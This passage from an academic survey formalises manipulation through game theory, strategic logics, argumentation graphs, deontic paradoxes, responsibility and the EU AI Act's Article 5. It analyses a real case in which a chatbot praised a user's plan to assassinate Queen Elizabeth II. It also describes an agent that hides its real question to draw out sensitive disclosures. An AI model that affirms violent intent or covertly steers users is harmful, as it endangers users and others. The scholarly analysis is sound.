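| nothing | buys once | buys once | could do either |
| subscribers get good service | subscribes | buys once | could do either |
| people who buy once get poor service | buys once | subscribes | could do either |
| subscribers get good service, and people who buy once get poor service | subscribes | subscribes | subscribes |
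| everyone gets good service | buys once | buys once | buys once |

The promise alone works only on the cautious customer, and the threat alone works only on the aggressive one, because the threat removes the outcome worth 3 that made buying once attractive. Together they work on all three customers, and the shop never has to carry out the threat. Artemov and Prud'homme expect their mechanism to extend beyond maximin players. In this example it does, but the shop has to disclose different things to different targets and make a threat it would rather not carry out.

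The maximin rule is a strong assumption, which Artemov and Prud'homme justify by A's ignorance of whether B is rational. But a customer who knows the shop's payoffs, and expects the shop to act on them, can work out that buying once will bring a payoff of 3. The shop's promise then adds no information, and the manipulation fails.

Even a customer who knows only that the shop wants subscribers could ask why it described the service for subscribers but not for people who buy once. If people who buy once got poor service, the shop would have had good reason to say so. That it didn't suggests they get good service, so the customer should buy once. Parikh and colleagues exclude this reasoning by assuming that the players do not think about the manipulator's motives. Artemov and Prud'homme's A does not think about them either, so their theorem applies to a target who trusts every disclosure and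 draws no conclusions from what is left out.

Other models give the target a greater ability to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* surveys how players' choices depend on what they believe about one another's beliefs and rationality. In *Games with Communication*, B announces its strategy, and A uses methods from the logic of belief revision to reorder her preferences among her own strategies. Pavan and Tirole (2026), in *Expectation Conformity in Strategic Cognition*, study equilibria in which players shape how they and others understand the game. In these equilibria, the incentive to do so can depend on whether others expect it, and a target is much harder to surprise.

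### Logics of strategic ability

These game models compute what B can achieve, but they have no formal language for stating it. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), developed by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman, provides one. Its basic formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ means that the group of agents C has a strategy that guarantees φ at the next step, whatever the other agents do. If G replaces X, the strategy guarantees that φ will always be true, and if F replaces X, it guarantees that φ will be true at some point. Unlike STIT operators, which describe what an agent is doing, ATL describes what agents could do. It therefore suits the question of whether a seller is able to manipulate a buyer, which one might want to answer before the seller has done anything.

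*A Logic for Strategic Reasoning* (van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge, 2005) added an operator for commitments. C_i(σ, φ) means that φ would be true if agent i committed to the strategy σ. To evaluate it, one deletes every transition in which i departs from σ and checks whether φ is true in the remaining model. This is the logical counterpart of removing branches from a game tree.

In their example, three agents want to fly a cargo from London to Paris by rocket. Agents 2 and 3 cannot guarantee by themselves that the cargo arrives, since agent 1 could interfere. They gain this ability if agent 1 commits to doing nothing.

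A strategy in this logic specifies an action in every situation, so a commitment covers everything the agent will do. The operator can express the shop's promise together with its threat, but not the promise alone, because the promise does not specify the service for single purchases. Selective disclosure would need partial strategies, which van der Hoek and colleagues mention as an alternative but do not adopt.

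#### Adding knowledge

Adding knowledge operators to ATL makes it possible to describe concealment. Let p be "the product has a fault" and q be "the buyer buys". Then

⟨⟨i⟩⟩F(q ∧ ¬K_j p)

means that the seller has a strategy which guarantees that the buyer will at some point buy the product without knowing of the fault. This formula covers hiding a fact about the product. Hiding the influence itself is harder to express, because the language also needs a way to say that the buyer does not know which strategy the seller is following.

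The manipulator's knowledge also matters. Suppose the shop can make only one announcement and does not know whether its customer is cautious or aggressive. The promise works on one kind of customer and the threat on the other, so the shop knows that one of the two will succeed, but not which one. In plain ATL, the shop still counts as able to get a subscription from either customer, because a suitable announcement exists in each case. Versions of ATL for agents with limited knowledge avoid this by requiring a strategy to prescribe the same action in situations that the agent cannot tell apart.

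#### Adding rationality

A further problem is familiar from STIT: if the buyer can always refuse, ⟨⟨i⟩⟩Fq is false, however persuasive the seller is.

Li, Lorini and Mittelmann (2025), in *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games*, give agents preferences over the possible courses of events and define a new operator, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩^rat, which means that the group C can guarantee a result while every member follows a strategy that is not dominated. In their example, two vehicles at an intersection can each go or wait. Both would like to cross, but they collide if they go at the same time. The first vehicle has a rational strategy to avoid a collision at the next step, which is to wait, but no rational strategy guarantees that it will ever cross.

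This operator does not solve the problem about the buyer, because it restricts only the strategies of the group that has the ability. Everyone else can still act irrationally. Since ⟨⟨i⟩⟩^rat Xφ implies ⟨⟨i⟩⟩Xφ, a rational ability to make someone buy is at least as rare as an ordinary one. Li and colleagues plan to study agents who assume that their opponents are at least minimally rational, and to add knowledge operators.

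In one of their proofs, they use a special proposition rat_j for "agent j is rational". With it, we can write a formula closer to what a theory of manipulation needs:

⟨⟨i⟩⟩X⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X(rat_j → q)

The seller can act now so that, one step later, whatever anyone does, the buyer buys if the buyer's choice is rational. (⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ stands for what the empty group can ensure, which is whatever is bound to happen.) This expresses Lorini and Sartor's idea of influence as a statement about ability. If "rational" means only "not dominated", the last column of the customer table shows that a promise alone does not make the statement true, but a promise and a threat together do.

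### Polls and Boolean games

Voting is the best-studied case of choosing dishonestly to get a better result. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a deterministic voting rule allows three or more candidates to win and is not a dictatorship, a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. But the voter usually has to know something about the other votes to benefit, and whoever supplies that information can influence the election.

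Suppose five people vote for a, b or c. The candidate with the most votes wins, and c wins any tie with b. Voter j likes a best and c least. If j knows nothing about the other four votes, voting for b is risky, because if two of the others vote for a and two for b, j's vote would make b win instead of a.

A pollster now truthfully tells j that nobody else is voting for a. The other four votes are divided between b and c, so one of them has at least two votes and a cannot win. Voting for b was risky before, but it is now never worse for j than voting for a, and it is better if b and c have two votes each, because it makes b win instead of c. A pollster who wants b to win needs to reveal nothing else. The maximin rule would not reflect this change, since the worst outcome for j is a victory for c whichever way j votes.

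True announcements can also change what happens in Boolean games, in which each player decides whether certain propositions are true and has a formula as a goal. Suppose one shop decides whether p is true ("the first shop opens on Sunday") and a second shop decides whether q is true ("the second shop opens on Sunday"). The first shop wants to do the same as the second. The second wants to do the opposite of the first, unless there is a festival (e), in which case it is satisfied either way. Their goals are:

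- first shop: p ↔ q;
- second shop: ¬(p ↔ q) ∨ e.

If both shops believe there is no festival, no outcome is stable. When they keep the same hours, the second shop wants to change, and when they keep different hours, the first shop does. If an outsider truthfully announces the festival, the second shop no longer has a reason to change when their hours match, so the two outcomes with the same hours become stable. The other two remain unstable. An outsider who wants the shops to keep the same hours can therefore achieve this by telling the truth, but only if there is a festival.

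In *Boolean Observation Games* (2022), the players have this power. Each player alone sees the values of certain variables, and cannot change them but chooses which to reveal and to whom. The players' goals concern who knows what, so a player's goal can be to conceal something. A seller who alone can see whether p is true might have the goal ¬K_j p, and can achieve it by revealing nothing. The model has less room for secret communication, because the other players can tell who has received information even when they do not learn what it was. If a seller shared a fact with a customer but not with a rival, the rival would still know that the customer had been told something.

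## Gradual manipulation in dialogue

A seller who cannot convince a customer with one remark that a product is sound may succeed with five, each of which makes the customer slightly more confident. In a logic with only a yes-or-no belief operator, the customer's belief changes only after the fifth remark, so that remark alone seems to have persuaded the customer. Such an operator also cannot capture cases where the target acts on a hope that falls well short of belief.

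### Counting possibilities

The simplest way to represent degrees of belief is to count possible worlds. In Budzyńska and Kacprzak's logic AG_n, a formula can express that an agent considers exactly d2 worlds possible and that φ is true at exactly d1 of them. The agent then believes φ to degree d1/d2. *Model checking of persuasion in multi-agent systems* describes a program, Perseus, that checks such formulas in a given model. But the formulas specify the number of worlds as well as the ratio, so testing whether an agent believes φ to degree 1/2 requires checking 1 world out of 2, 2 out of 4, 3 out of 6 and so on. *Changing Probabilistic Beliefs in Persuasion* (Budzyńska and Kacprzak, 2010) therefore adds probabilities to AG_n, using a dynamic logic by Barteld Kooi.

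In their example, a safe opens with two of five numbered keys. John has the right two, keys 3 and 5, but does not know it. Ann has the other three and does know. She tells John, falsely, that the safe needs one odd and one even key, and offers to trade her key 2 for his key 3. John initially considers all ten possible pairs equally likely. How he treats Ann's claim depends on a trust value, which is 1 if he accepts whatever she says, ½ if he ignores it and 0 if he believes the opposite. The table gives the probability John assigns to having the right keys.

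| John's trust in Ann | At the start | After her claim | After the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 0 | 1/6 |
| ½ | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 0 | 1/10 | 1/4 | 0 |

A trusting John thinks he has only a 1/6 chance of holding the right keys after the trade, but he thinks he has no chance without it, so he trades and can no longer open the safe. A John who believes the opposite of what Ann says is just as vulnerable, because she can mislead him by telling the truth. If she says that the two keys are both odd or both even, he concludes that one is odd and one is even, and his probabilities become those in the first row.

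In Kooi's logic, nobody can make a person doubt something they are already certain of. Budzyńska and Kacprzak let an announcement bring back possibilities that the listener had excluded, though the modeller has to decide which ones for each application. They leave modelling actions that change trust for later work. This is a serious gap for modelling gradual manipulation, since the early steps often serve only to build trust.

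### Arguments with strengths

Probabilities measure how sure the target is, but they do not record the target's reasons. Formal argumentation represents reasons as a graph. In a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, each argument has a base score between 0 and 1 and can attack or support other arguments. A strength function then computes each argument's strength from its base score, attackers and supporters.

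*Equilibria in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Dialogues* (Brännström and Kampik, 2026) gives an example with three arguments, a, b and c, which have base scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. Argument c supports a and attacks b, and a supports b. Under the paper's strength function, net support of s raises a base score x to x + (1 − x)s.

- Nothing attacks or supports c, so its strength is 0.3.
- The strength of a is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58.
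- The net support for b is 0.58 − 0.3 = 0.28, so its strength is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.424.

Without c, a would have a strength of 0.4 and b a strength of 0.52. A single remark can therefore make one conclusion more credible and another less credible.

### Adding beliefs to the graph

Brännström and colleagues extend these graphs with beliefs. Both agents can see the arguments, but each has private beliefs about them. An agent can believe an argument, an attack or a support, disbelieve it, or do neither. B_j^t p means that j believes p at step t, and D_j^t p means that j disbelieves p at step t. D_j^t p is stronger than "not B_j^t p", which means only that j does not believe p at step t.

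Two axioms determine how beliefs change:

- *Attack:* B_j^t p ∧ B_j^t(p attacks q) ∧ not B_j^t(r supports q) ⊃ D_j^(t+1) q
- *Support:* B_j^t p ∧ B_j^t(p supports q) ∧ not B_j^t(r attacks q) ⊃ B_j^(t+1) q

If j believes an argument and believes that it attacks q, then j disbelieves q at the next step, unless j believes that something supports q. Under the support axiom, if j believes an argument and believes that it supports q, then j believes q at the next step, unless j believes that something attacks q. An inertia rule keeps all other beliefs unchanged.

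To measure an argument's strength for a particular agent, one removes the attacks and supports that the agent disbelieves, then counts each belief as an extra supporter of its argument and each disbelief as an extra attacker. Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025), in *Formal Verification of Manipulation in Human-Agent Interaction*, illustrate this with a function that adds supports and subtracts attacks. In their example, q supports p and p supports h, with base scores of 0.4 for q, 0.6 for p and 0.4 for h, and each belief or disbelief has a weight of 0.2. For an agent who believes everything, h has a strength of 2.0. For a speaker who disbelieves q and its support for p, h has a strength of 1.4. This speaker asserts q to raise the other agent's belief in h. Strengths are supposed to lie between 0 and 1, so the function would need rescaling.

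As in van Ditmarsch's logic of announcements, whether a speaker is truthful, lying or bluffing depends only on whether the speaker believes the argument, disbelieves it or does neither. For a speaker i and a target j, the three conditions for manipulation are as follows:

- *Belief change:* the strength of an argument q for j crosses a threshold θ between one step and the next.
- *Intention:* i believes that j will believe q at the next step, B_i^t B_j^(t+1) q.
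- *Concealment:* j believes in a chain of two or more attacks or supports that leads from i's argument p to q, but does not believe that p attacks or supports q directly.

A dialogue is successful manipulation if all three hold for some argument. Honesty is not a condition, so a manipulator can be truthful throughout.

### The chatbot dialogue

The main example comes from the case of a man sentenced to nine years for trying to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after a chatbot encouraged him. He told the chatbot he thought killing her was his purpose, and it answered that this was very wise. When he asked why, it said he was very well trained.

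The model has four arguments: the user's *claim*, the chatbot's *praise*, the user's *question* and the chatbot's remark about his *training*. Each has a base score of 0.3, which is also the threshold. The praise supports the claim, the question attacks the praise, and the remark about training attacks the question.

| Step | Move | Strength of the claim for the user | The user's attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
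| 0 | the user makes the claim | 0.2 | disbelieves the claim and the praise |
| 1 | the chatbot gives the praise | 0.2 | believes the praise, still disbelieves the claim |
| 2 | the user asks the question | 0.8 | believes the claim, the praise and the question |
| 3 | the chatbot mentions the training | 0.4 | believes the claim but now disbelieves the praise |
| 4 | the conversation closes | 0.8 | believes the claim and the praise, disbelieves the question |

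Brännström and colleagues do not give the strength function they used for these figures, but the additive function reproduces all five if each belief or disbelief has a weight of 0.1, no strength falls below zero, and each new argument starts to count one step after its speaker makes it.

1. At steps 0 and 1, only the user's disbelief affects the claim, which has a strength of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.
2. At step 2, the praise counts. The user believes it, so its strength is 0.4, and the claim rises to 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8.
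3. At step 3, the question counts too and has a strength of 0.4. It reduces the praise to zero, which leaves the claim at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.
4. At step 4, the remark about training reduces the question to zero. The praise returns to 0.4 and the claim to 0.8.

In the model, the chatbot lies when it praises the user, because it disbelieves the praise, and it bluffs about the training. It also expects the user to believe the praise. The remark about training affects the praise only through the question, which satisfies the definition of concealment. Between steps 3 and 4, the user goes from disbelieving the praise to believing it, so all three conditions hold and the chatbot has manipulated the user into believing the praise.

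The axioms do not produce this last change of belief. At step 3 the user believes the question and, by inertia, still believes that it attacks the praise. Nothing supports the praise, so the attack axiom makes the user disbelieve it at step 4, and inertia would preserve that disbelief. The user believes the praise again only because the example lists it among his beliefs. Brännström and colleagues plan to look for axioms about defence, where one argument protects another by attacking its attacker. Deriving the last change of belief in this example requires such an axiom.

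The verdict also concerns the less important belief. The most important change happens at step 2, when the user comes to believe his own claim. That change does not count as manipulation, because the praise supports the claim directly and the model includes no expectation by the chatbot about the claim.

### Problems with the definitions

A threshold brings back some of the problems with yes-or-no belief. When the claim goes from 0.4 to 0.8 at the end of the dialogue, its strength doubles, but this does not count as a belief change because both values are above 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the same figures would mean that the user changes their mind about the claim two more times. A manipulator who strengthens a belief the target already holds never satisfies the condition.

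The threshold and the axioms can also give conflicting results. Using the weights from the chatbot dialogue, suppose a buyer believes that a product is sound, believes a review that counts against it, and disbelieves an advertisement but thinks it would support the product's soundness if it were right. The attack axiom therefore does not apply, and the buyer goes on believing that the product is sound. But the strength of that belief is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is below the threshold.

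Concealment, as defined here, doesn't require hiding anything. Suppose an honest seller tells a customer that a fridge is quiet. The customer objects that a review calls it loud, and the seller truthfully answers that the review is about last year's model. The customer believes again that the fridge is quiet, as the seller expected. The answer affects the original statement only through the objection, which counts as concealment even though the customer followed every step. All three conditions hold, so the honest seller counts as a successful manipulator. A seller who invents a laboratory test that directly supports the claim that the fridge is quiet does not count, because there is no intermediate argument. Brännström and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary and sufficient for manipulation, but the honest seller is a counterexample to sufficiency and the dishonest one to necessity.

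Like EVAL, the definition of intention does not distinguish aiming at an effect from foreseeing it. If a seller warns a customer about a fault and foresees that the customer will think less of the shop, the definition implies that the seller intends that result. It also implies that a swindler who doubts a trick will work does not intend to deceive, even if the target falls for it. Leturc and Bonnet's separate operator for deliberate effects avoids the mistake about the seller but not the one about the swindler, because agents in their logic know that they succeed at whatever they deliberately do.

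Brännström and Kampik's framework can distinguish intended effects from merely foreseen ones, because it gives agents objectives as well as arguments. An agent's objectives are to raise or lower the strength of particular arguments, and the agent can rank them. In their example, the first agent wants arguments a and b both to be strong but cares more about a, so it puts forward c, which raises the strength of a by 0.18 and lowers that of b by 0.096. The agent can foresee that c will weaken b, even though its objective is to strengthen b. An agent can also have an objective without any confidence that it will succeed. However, the framework doesn't include private beliefs, so it cannot represent lying. A theory of manipulation would need objectives and beliefs in the same model.

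Even then, someone has to supply the speakers' private beliefs, because the transcript shows only which arguments they made. Brännström and colleagues assume that the user disbelieved his own claim at the start, and therefore class his opening statement as a lie. If he believed it, which is the more natural reading, the claim starts at 0.4 and never crosses the threshold. If the chatbot had no expectations about what the user would believe, the same words would not be manipulation. (Whether such a system has beliefs at all is a further question.) The method cannot detect manipulation from the words alone, but it can show what follows from a hypothesis about the speakers' minds, and its step-by-step record makes that hypothesis easier to criticise.

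### Hiding a question

Gradual influence can also target what people are willing to talk about. *A Formal Framework for Deceptive Topic Planning in Information-Seeking Dialogues* (Brännström, Dignum and Nieves, 2023) models a software "seeker" that wants information a person is not yet willing to give. The seeker hides its real question and starts with easier topics, a strategy taken from nurses who ask patients about sensitive matters. In the example, an assistant that wants to ask an elderly person about loneliness begins by asking about grandchildren.

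The graph has topics in place of arguments, and a topic's strength is the person's estimated willingness to discuss it. The seeker learns the links between topics from the answers. If something the person says bears on both grandchildren and loneliness, the seeker infers that talking about one makes the other easier or harder to raise. Two rules limit its choice of topics:

- The person's willingness to discuss the hidden topic must never fall from one step to the next.
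- The seeker may open a topic only if the person's willingness is between a lower and an upper bound.

*Goal-Hiding Information-Seeking Dialogues* (Brännström, Dignum and Nieves, 2023) lets the seeker ask about a topic only when the person's willingness to discuss it is between 0.5 and 0.7. The lower bound is meant to respect the person's willingness, and the upper bound is meant to prevent the seeker from promoting a topic too much. Oddly, if willingness to discuss loneliness jumps from 0.4 to 0.8, the seeker can never ask about it, because 0.8 is above the upper bound and the rules don't allow willingness to fall.

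The seeker's behaviour can fall outside the 2025 definition of manipulation, because the seeker need not say anything false or change any belief about an argument. It does fit Leturc and Bonnet's definition if the seeker deliberately gets the person to disclose something and deliberately hides that it is doing so. The lower bound is only a partial defence, because it ensures that the person is willing when asked, but the seeker has spent the conversation making them willing.

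Brännström and colleagues suggest that the same model could help detect people with harmful hidden goals on social media. A detector would have to recognise the strategy from the order of topics, but an ordinary conversation that drifts from grandchildren to loneliness has the same order.

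## When manipulation is forbidden and who is responsible

Manipulation is not always wrong. People can agree that Barnhill's flirting nurse manipulates her patient while disagreeing about whether she should. Leturc and Bonnet's definition does not settle whether manipulation is wrong, so a rule against it needs a separate formula that places influence under the obligation operator O. The effect of the rule depends on which part of the manipulation it covers.

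### Outcome, influence and concealment

Let i be a financial adviser, j a client, and q "the client buys a certain fund". In the notation of KBE, where Ed_i stands for i's deliberate effects and E_j for anything j's actions lead to, three different bans are possible:

- *Outcome:* O ¬q. The client ought not to buy the fund.
- *Influence:* O ¬Ed_i E_j q. The adviser must not deliberately get the client to buy it.
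- *Concealment:* O ¬Ed_i ¬K_j Ed_i E_j q. The adviser must not deliberately keep the client from knowing that the adviser deliberately got the client to buy it.

Four cases separate them.

| What happens | Outcome ban | Influence ban | Concealment ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client buys the fund without any advice | broken | kept | kept |
| The adviser openly talks the client into buying | broken | broken | kept |
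| The adviser steers the client into buying and hides it | broken | broken | broken |
| The adviser destroys all records of past advice, so that no client can ever know who was steered, but leaves this client alone, and the client doesn't buy | kept | kept | broken |

In KBE, whatever the adviser deliberately gets the client to do happens, so Ed_i E_j q implies q. Because O is a normal operator, the outcome ban therefore implies the influence ban. The influence ban does not imply the outcome ban. Much consumer protection depends on this difference, because it lets customers buy a product while forbidding sellers to steer them into buying it.

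Lorini and Sartor's influence operator gives a different result, because influence in their sense does not guarantee the act. An adviser who puts pressure on a client that would make a rational client act breaks a ban on this kind of influence, even if the client irrationally declines. The outcome ban therefore no longer implies the influence ban, which is an advantage if the rule is supposed to cover failed attempts. A pitch too clumsy to work on any rational client still breaks neither ban.

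Rules can also protect what people believe. Réka Markovich and Olivier Roy have analysed freedom of thought as a right against interference. A mere permission, P B_j p, would not be enough for such a right, since it means only that j does nothing wrong by believing p. It leaves everyone else free to change j's mind. A right against i requires a duty of i's, and the simplest candidate is

O ¬E_i B_j p ∧ O ¬E_i ¬B_j p

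so that i must neither cause j to believe p nor prevent it. If this held for every agent and every proposition, it would forbid teaching. One could limit the ban to persuasion that hides its source, O ¬Ed_i(B_j p ∧ ¬K_j Ed_i B_j p), but then a government could indoctrinate people as long as it did so openly.

### The guardian's paradox

Somebody, perhaps a regulator, a moderator or a relative of the buyer, has to notice when a seller breaks the rules. Expressing this guardian's duty in logic leads to a paradox that the logician Lennart Åqvist published in 1967. Let m be "the seller manipulates the buyer" and let g be the guardian.

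1. The seller is manipulating the buyer, and the guardian ought to know it: O K_g m.
2. Knowledge implies truth, so K_g m → m is valid.
3. O is normal, so whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory.
4. Therefore O m. The seller ought to manipulate the buyer.

If manipulation is also forbidden, O ¬m, the two obligations contradict each other.

Requiring the guardian only to know *whether* there is manipulation, O(K_g m ∨ K_g ¬m), is consistent with the ban, but the requirement and the ban together imply O K_g ¬m, that the guardian ought to know there is no manipulation. No guardian can know this while the seller is manipulating the buyer. Replacing knowledge with belief also avoids the paradox, since beliefs can be false, but then a guardian who accuses sellers at random and happens to be right has met the obligation.

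#### Giving up closure

One could reject step 3 and interpret O with neighbourhood semantics. Suppose there are three worlds, where the manipulation goes unnoticed in w, the guardian knows about it in u, and it does not occur in v. Then K_g m is true only at u, m is true at w and u, and ¬m is true only at v. If the obligatory sets include {u} and {v} but not {w, u}, then O K_g m and O ¬m are true and O m is false.

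This blocks the derivation but has serious drawbacks. The sets {u} and {v} don't overlap, so no world satisfies both duties, and we must give up the principle that two obligations combine into one, since it would make a contradiction obligatory. We also lose the useful inference from the outcome ban to the influence ban, which relied on step 3. And the model doesn't represent the fact that the guardian has something to know only because the seller has done something wrong.

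#### Conditional obligation

Conditional obligation does explain this. O(φ | ψ) means that φ is true in the best of the worlds where ψ is true. If v ranks first, u second and w last, then O(¬m | ⊤) is true because the best world overall contains no manipulation. O(K_g m | m) is true because the best world with manipulation is the one where the guardian knows about it. O(m | m) is also true, but it means only that the best worlds with manipulation contain manipulation.

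The paradox seems to return when we apply the rule. The seller is manipulating the buyer, so the guardian seems to have an actual duty to know, not just a conditional one. The dyadic deontic logic of José Carmo and Andrew Jones handles this by separating ideal from actual obligations and requiring that an actual obligation concern something that can still go either way. Once the manipulation has happened, the guardian can still find out or fail to, but nobody can undo it. K_g m can therefore be an actual obligation without m being one. If the seller could still stop, the actual obligation would be to prevent the manipulation instead. Both results fit ordinary judgement.

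#### Obligations to act

Another reply is that obligations apply to actions, and that "ought to know" is a loose way of speaking. In Cignarale's logic, the formula O_i(α | φ) means that agent i ought to perform action α under the condition φ. The logic has no formula for "it ought to be that m". O_i(α | φ) is true if φ would hold after α and no other action available to i has a higher expected value. Each world has a number for how desirable it is, and an action's expected value is the average of these numbers over the worlds that i would still consider possible after the action.

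The Miners' Puzzle illustrates the averaging. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody knows which. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. Blocking either shaft saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

Suppose the guardian's action is reading the seller's messages. O_g(read | K_g m) implies O_g(read | m), but this makes only the reading obligatory, so the paradox disappears.

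This logic can imply that a guardian ought not to read messages that would reveal manipulation. Suppose the world with manipulation is worth 0 and the world without it 10. Reading the messages would leave only the first world possible, with a value of 0, while looking away leaves both possible, with an average of 5, so the guardian ought to look away. Actions in this logic change what agents know but not the value of each world, so bad news only lowers the average. To avoid this, the modeller has to include worlds where the discovery leads to help for the target.

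The other difficulty is an axiom that makes O_g(α | K_g m) equivalent to K_g O_g(α | m). If m is a basic proposition, O_g(α | m) implies m, so the guardian would have to know of the manipulation before having any duty to discover it. The truth conditions do not support this, because the guardian can learn something new from an action that is possible only if there is manipulation. The axiom holds only if the guardian already knows that the action is possible, and Cignarale's soundness proof needs to be corrected.

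### Duties after the fact

A duty to warn the target after manipulation is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it arises from the violation of another duty. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, analyse such duties with a template from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Applied to the sale, with r for "the seller warns the buyer", it looks like this:

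1. The seller ought not to manipulate the buyer: O ¬m.
2. It ought to be that the seller gives no warning if there is no manipulation: O(¬m → ¬r).
3. If the seller manipulates the buyer, the seller ought to give a warning: m → O r.
4. The seller manipulates the buyer: m.

In standard deontic logic, the first two lines imply O ¬r and the last two imply O r, which is a contradiction. Rewriting the third line as O(m → r) doesn't help, because that formula already follows from O ¬m, as does O(m → "the seller manipulates someone else as well").

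Lawniczak and Benzmüller acknowledge that "need not" may be a better reading of the second line than "must not". But if only a true statement counts as a warning, r implies m, so O r implies O m even without the second line. This is Åqvist's paradox with warning in place of knowing. Conditional obligation solves both problems because O(¬m | ⊤) and O(r | m) are consistent.

In KBE, the duty to warn a buyer of hidden manipulation is impossible to fulfil. The formula for such manipulation is true only if the buyer does not know of the seller's influence, and a successful warning would give the buyer that knowledge in the same world. No world can therefore contain both the manipulation and a successful warning. A logic with time can avoid this by placing the manipulation at one moment and the warning at the next.

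The duty may also fall on someone other than the wrongdoer. Under the EU's AI Act, if an organisation that assesses AI systems stops meeting the Act's requirements, the authority that designated it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. A shopping platform's duty to warn buyers about a seller would have the same structure.

Some duties depend on belief instead of fact. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take corrective action if they "consider or have reason to consider" that a system breaks the rules. The belief operator B can express "consider", but neither B nor the knowledge operator K can express "have reason to consider", because a provider can have reason to believe something without believing it.

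### Control and responsibility

In *Influence and Responsibility* (2015), Lorini and Sartor treated control as the ability to influence, and distinguished causal from normative responsibility for what other people do. This ability can be written with their earlier operator as ◇[i infl j]p, which means that some choice open to i would influence j to bring about p. A platform can therefore have control over its sellers without ever influencing them.

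Causing someone's act is neither necessary nor sufficient for being answerable for it. The friend who asks for help with moving house causes the other friend to help, but breaks no duty. A platform that could have got a seller to disclose a fault, and was supposed to, may be answerable for the seller's silence even though it did nothing to cause it. The KBE theorem about acting through another concerns only causation.

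Naumov and Tao (2023), in *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games*, compare two ways of assigning responsibility for an outcome φ:

- An agent is responsible for *seeing to* φ if the agent knows, given the chosen action, that φ will result, and did not know beforehand that φ was unavoidable.
- An agent is *counterfactually* responsible for φ if φ is true and the agent had an action that the agent knew would prevent it.

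An example from Joseph Halpern illustrates the difference. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. The results below assume that both companies know how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish.

| Amount that kills the fish | Who sees to the deaths | Who is counterfactually responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | neither | both |
| 80 kg | A | A |
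| 50 kg | both | neither |

An ordinary sale resembles the first row. The seller must offer the product and the buyer must accept it, so either can prevent the sale alone. Both are counterfactually responsible for the purchase, but neither sees to it. The same is true when the seller is honest, so a seller's responsibility for the purchase does not show that the seller manipulated the buyer.

If a trusting buyer will believe whatever the seller says, a seller who lies sees to it that the buyer has a false belief, and could have prevented that belief by keeping quiet. If two websites tell the buyer the same lie and either would have been enough to convince the buyer, the case resembles the last row, because both websites see to the false belief but neither could have prevented it.

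Ignorance can rule out seeing to a harm without ruling out counterfactual responsibility for it. Suppose the lethal amount is 80 kilograms, but company A thinks it might be 120. A does not see to the deaths, because for all it knows the fish will survive. It is still counterfactually responsible, because it knows that they will survive if it dumps nothing. Similarly, the shop whose software picked an anxiety-inducing layout did not know what the layout would do, but if it knew that a plain page was harmless, it is counterfactually responsible for its customers' anxiety. This is close to negligence, which definitions of manipulation based on deliberate effects leave out.

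Ignorance can also remove both kinds of responsibility. In a firing squad where everyone's gun is loaded, each shooter sees to the prisoner's death, though none could have prevented it alone. If some guns contain blanks and nobody knows which, no shooter is responsible in either sense. A company could divide a manipulative campaign in the same way, so that no team knows whether its part has any effect. Naumov and Tao point to a notion of group responsibility that would still apply, since the teams together could have prevented the result.

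Counterfactual responsibility can be defined in terms of seeing to it:

CF_i φ ↔ φ ∧ ST_i ¬ST_i ¬φ

Here CF_i and ST_i stand for the two kinds of responsibility. The right-hand side means that φ is true and i refrained from preventing it. Naumov and Tao prove that the reverse definition is impossible, using two games with a single player, Alice. She has three actions: *a* guarantees p, *c* leaves p open, and *b* guarantees p in the first game but leaves it open in the second. Alice chooses *b*, and p turns out true. She sees to p only in the first game. But she has no action that rules p out in either game, and every formula that uses only knowledge and counterfactual responsibility has the same truth value in both.

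### The European AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban became enforceable on 2 August 2025. About a year after the ban began to apply, the Forum knew of no enforcement action. An amendment of 8 July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but, according to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, did not roll back anything already in force. The amendment also added two bans on sexual imagery, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

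Point (a) of Article 5(1) covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The table lists the other conditions in order.

| Wording of the Act | Closest formal counterpart |
|---|---|
| "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" | none in KBE or EVAL, which lack a notion of unawareness |
| "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | partly covered by the definitions of manipulation and deception |
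| "with the objective, or the effect" | Ed_i for the objective, E_i for the effect |
| "materially distorting the behaviour" | influence, but without "materially" |
| "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | none |
| a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" | strong influence, which requires only that they might not have taken it |
| "reasonably likely to cause" someone "significant harm" | none, since it requires both probabilities and a scale of harm |

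The most serious gap is that the logics describe what targets know, believe and choose, but not whether their ability to weigh a decision is impaired. A target in a possible-worlds model draws every valid conclusion from what they know or believe, even if the real person is anxious or tired.

The Act does not require manipulative techniques to be hidden, so it could cover a chatbot that causes significant harm by openly making users feel guilty. Under KBE, this would not be manipulation. Under Recital 29 of the Act, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

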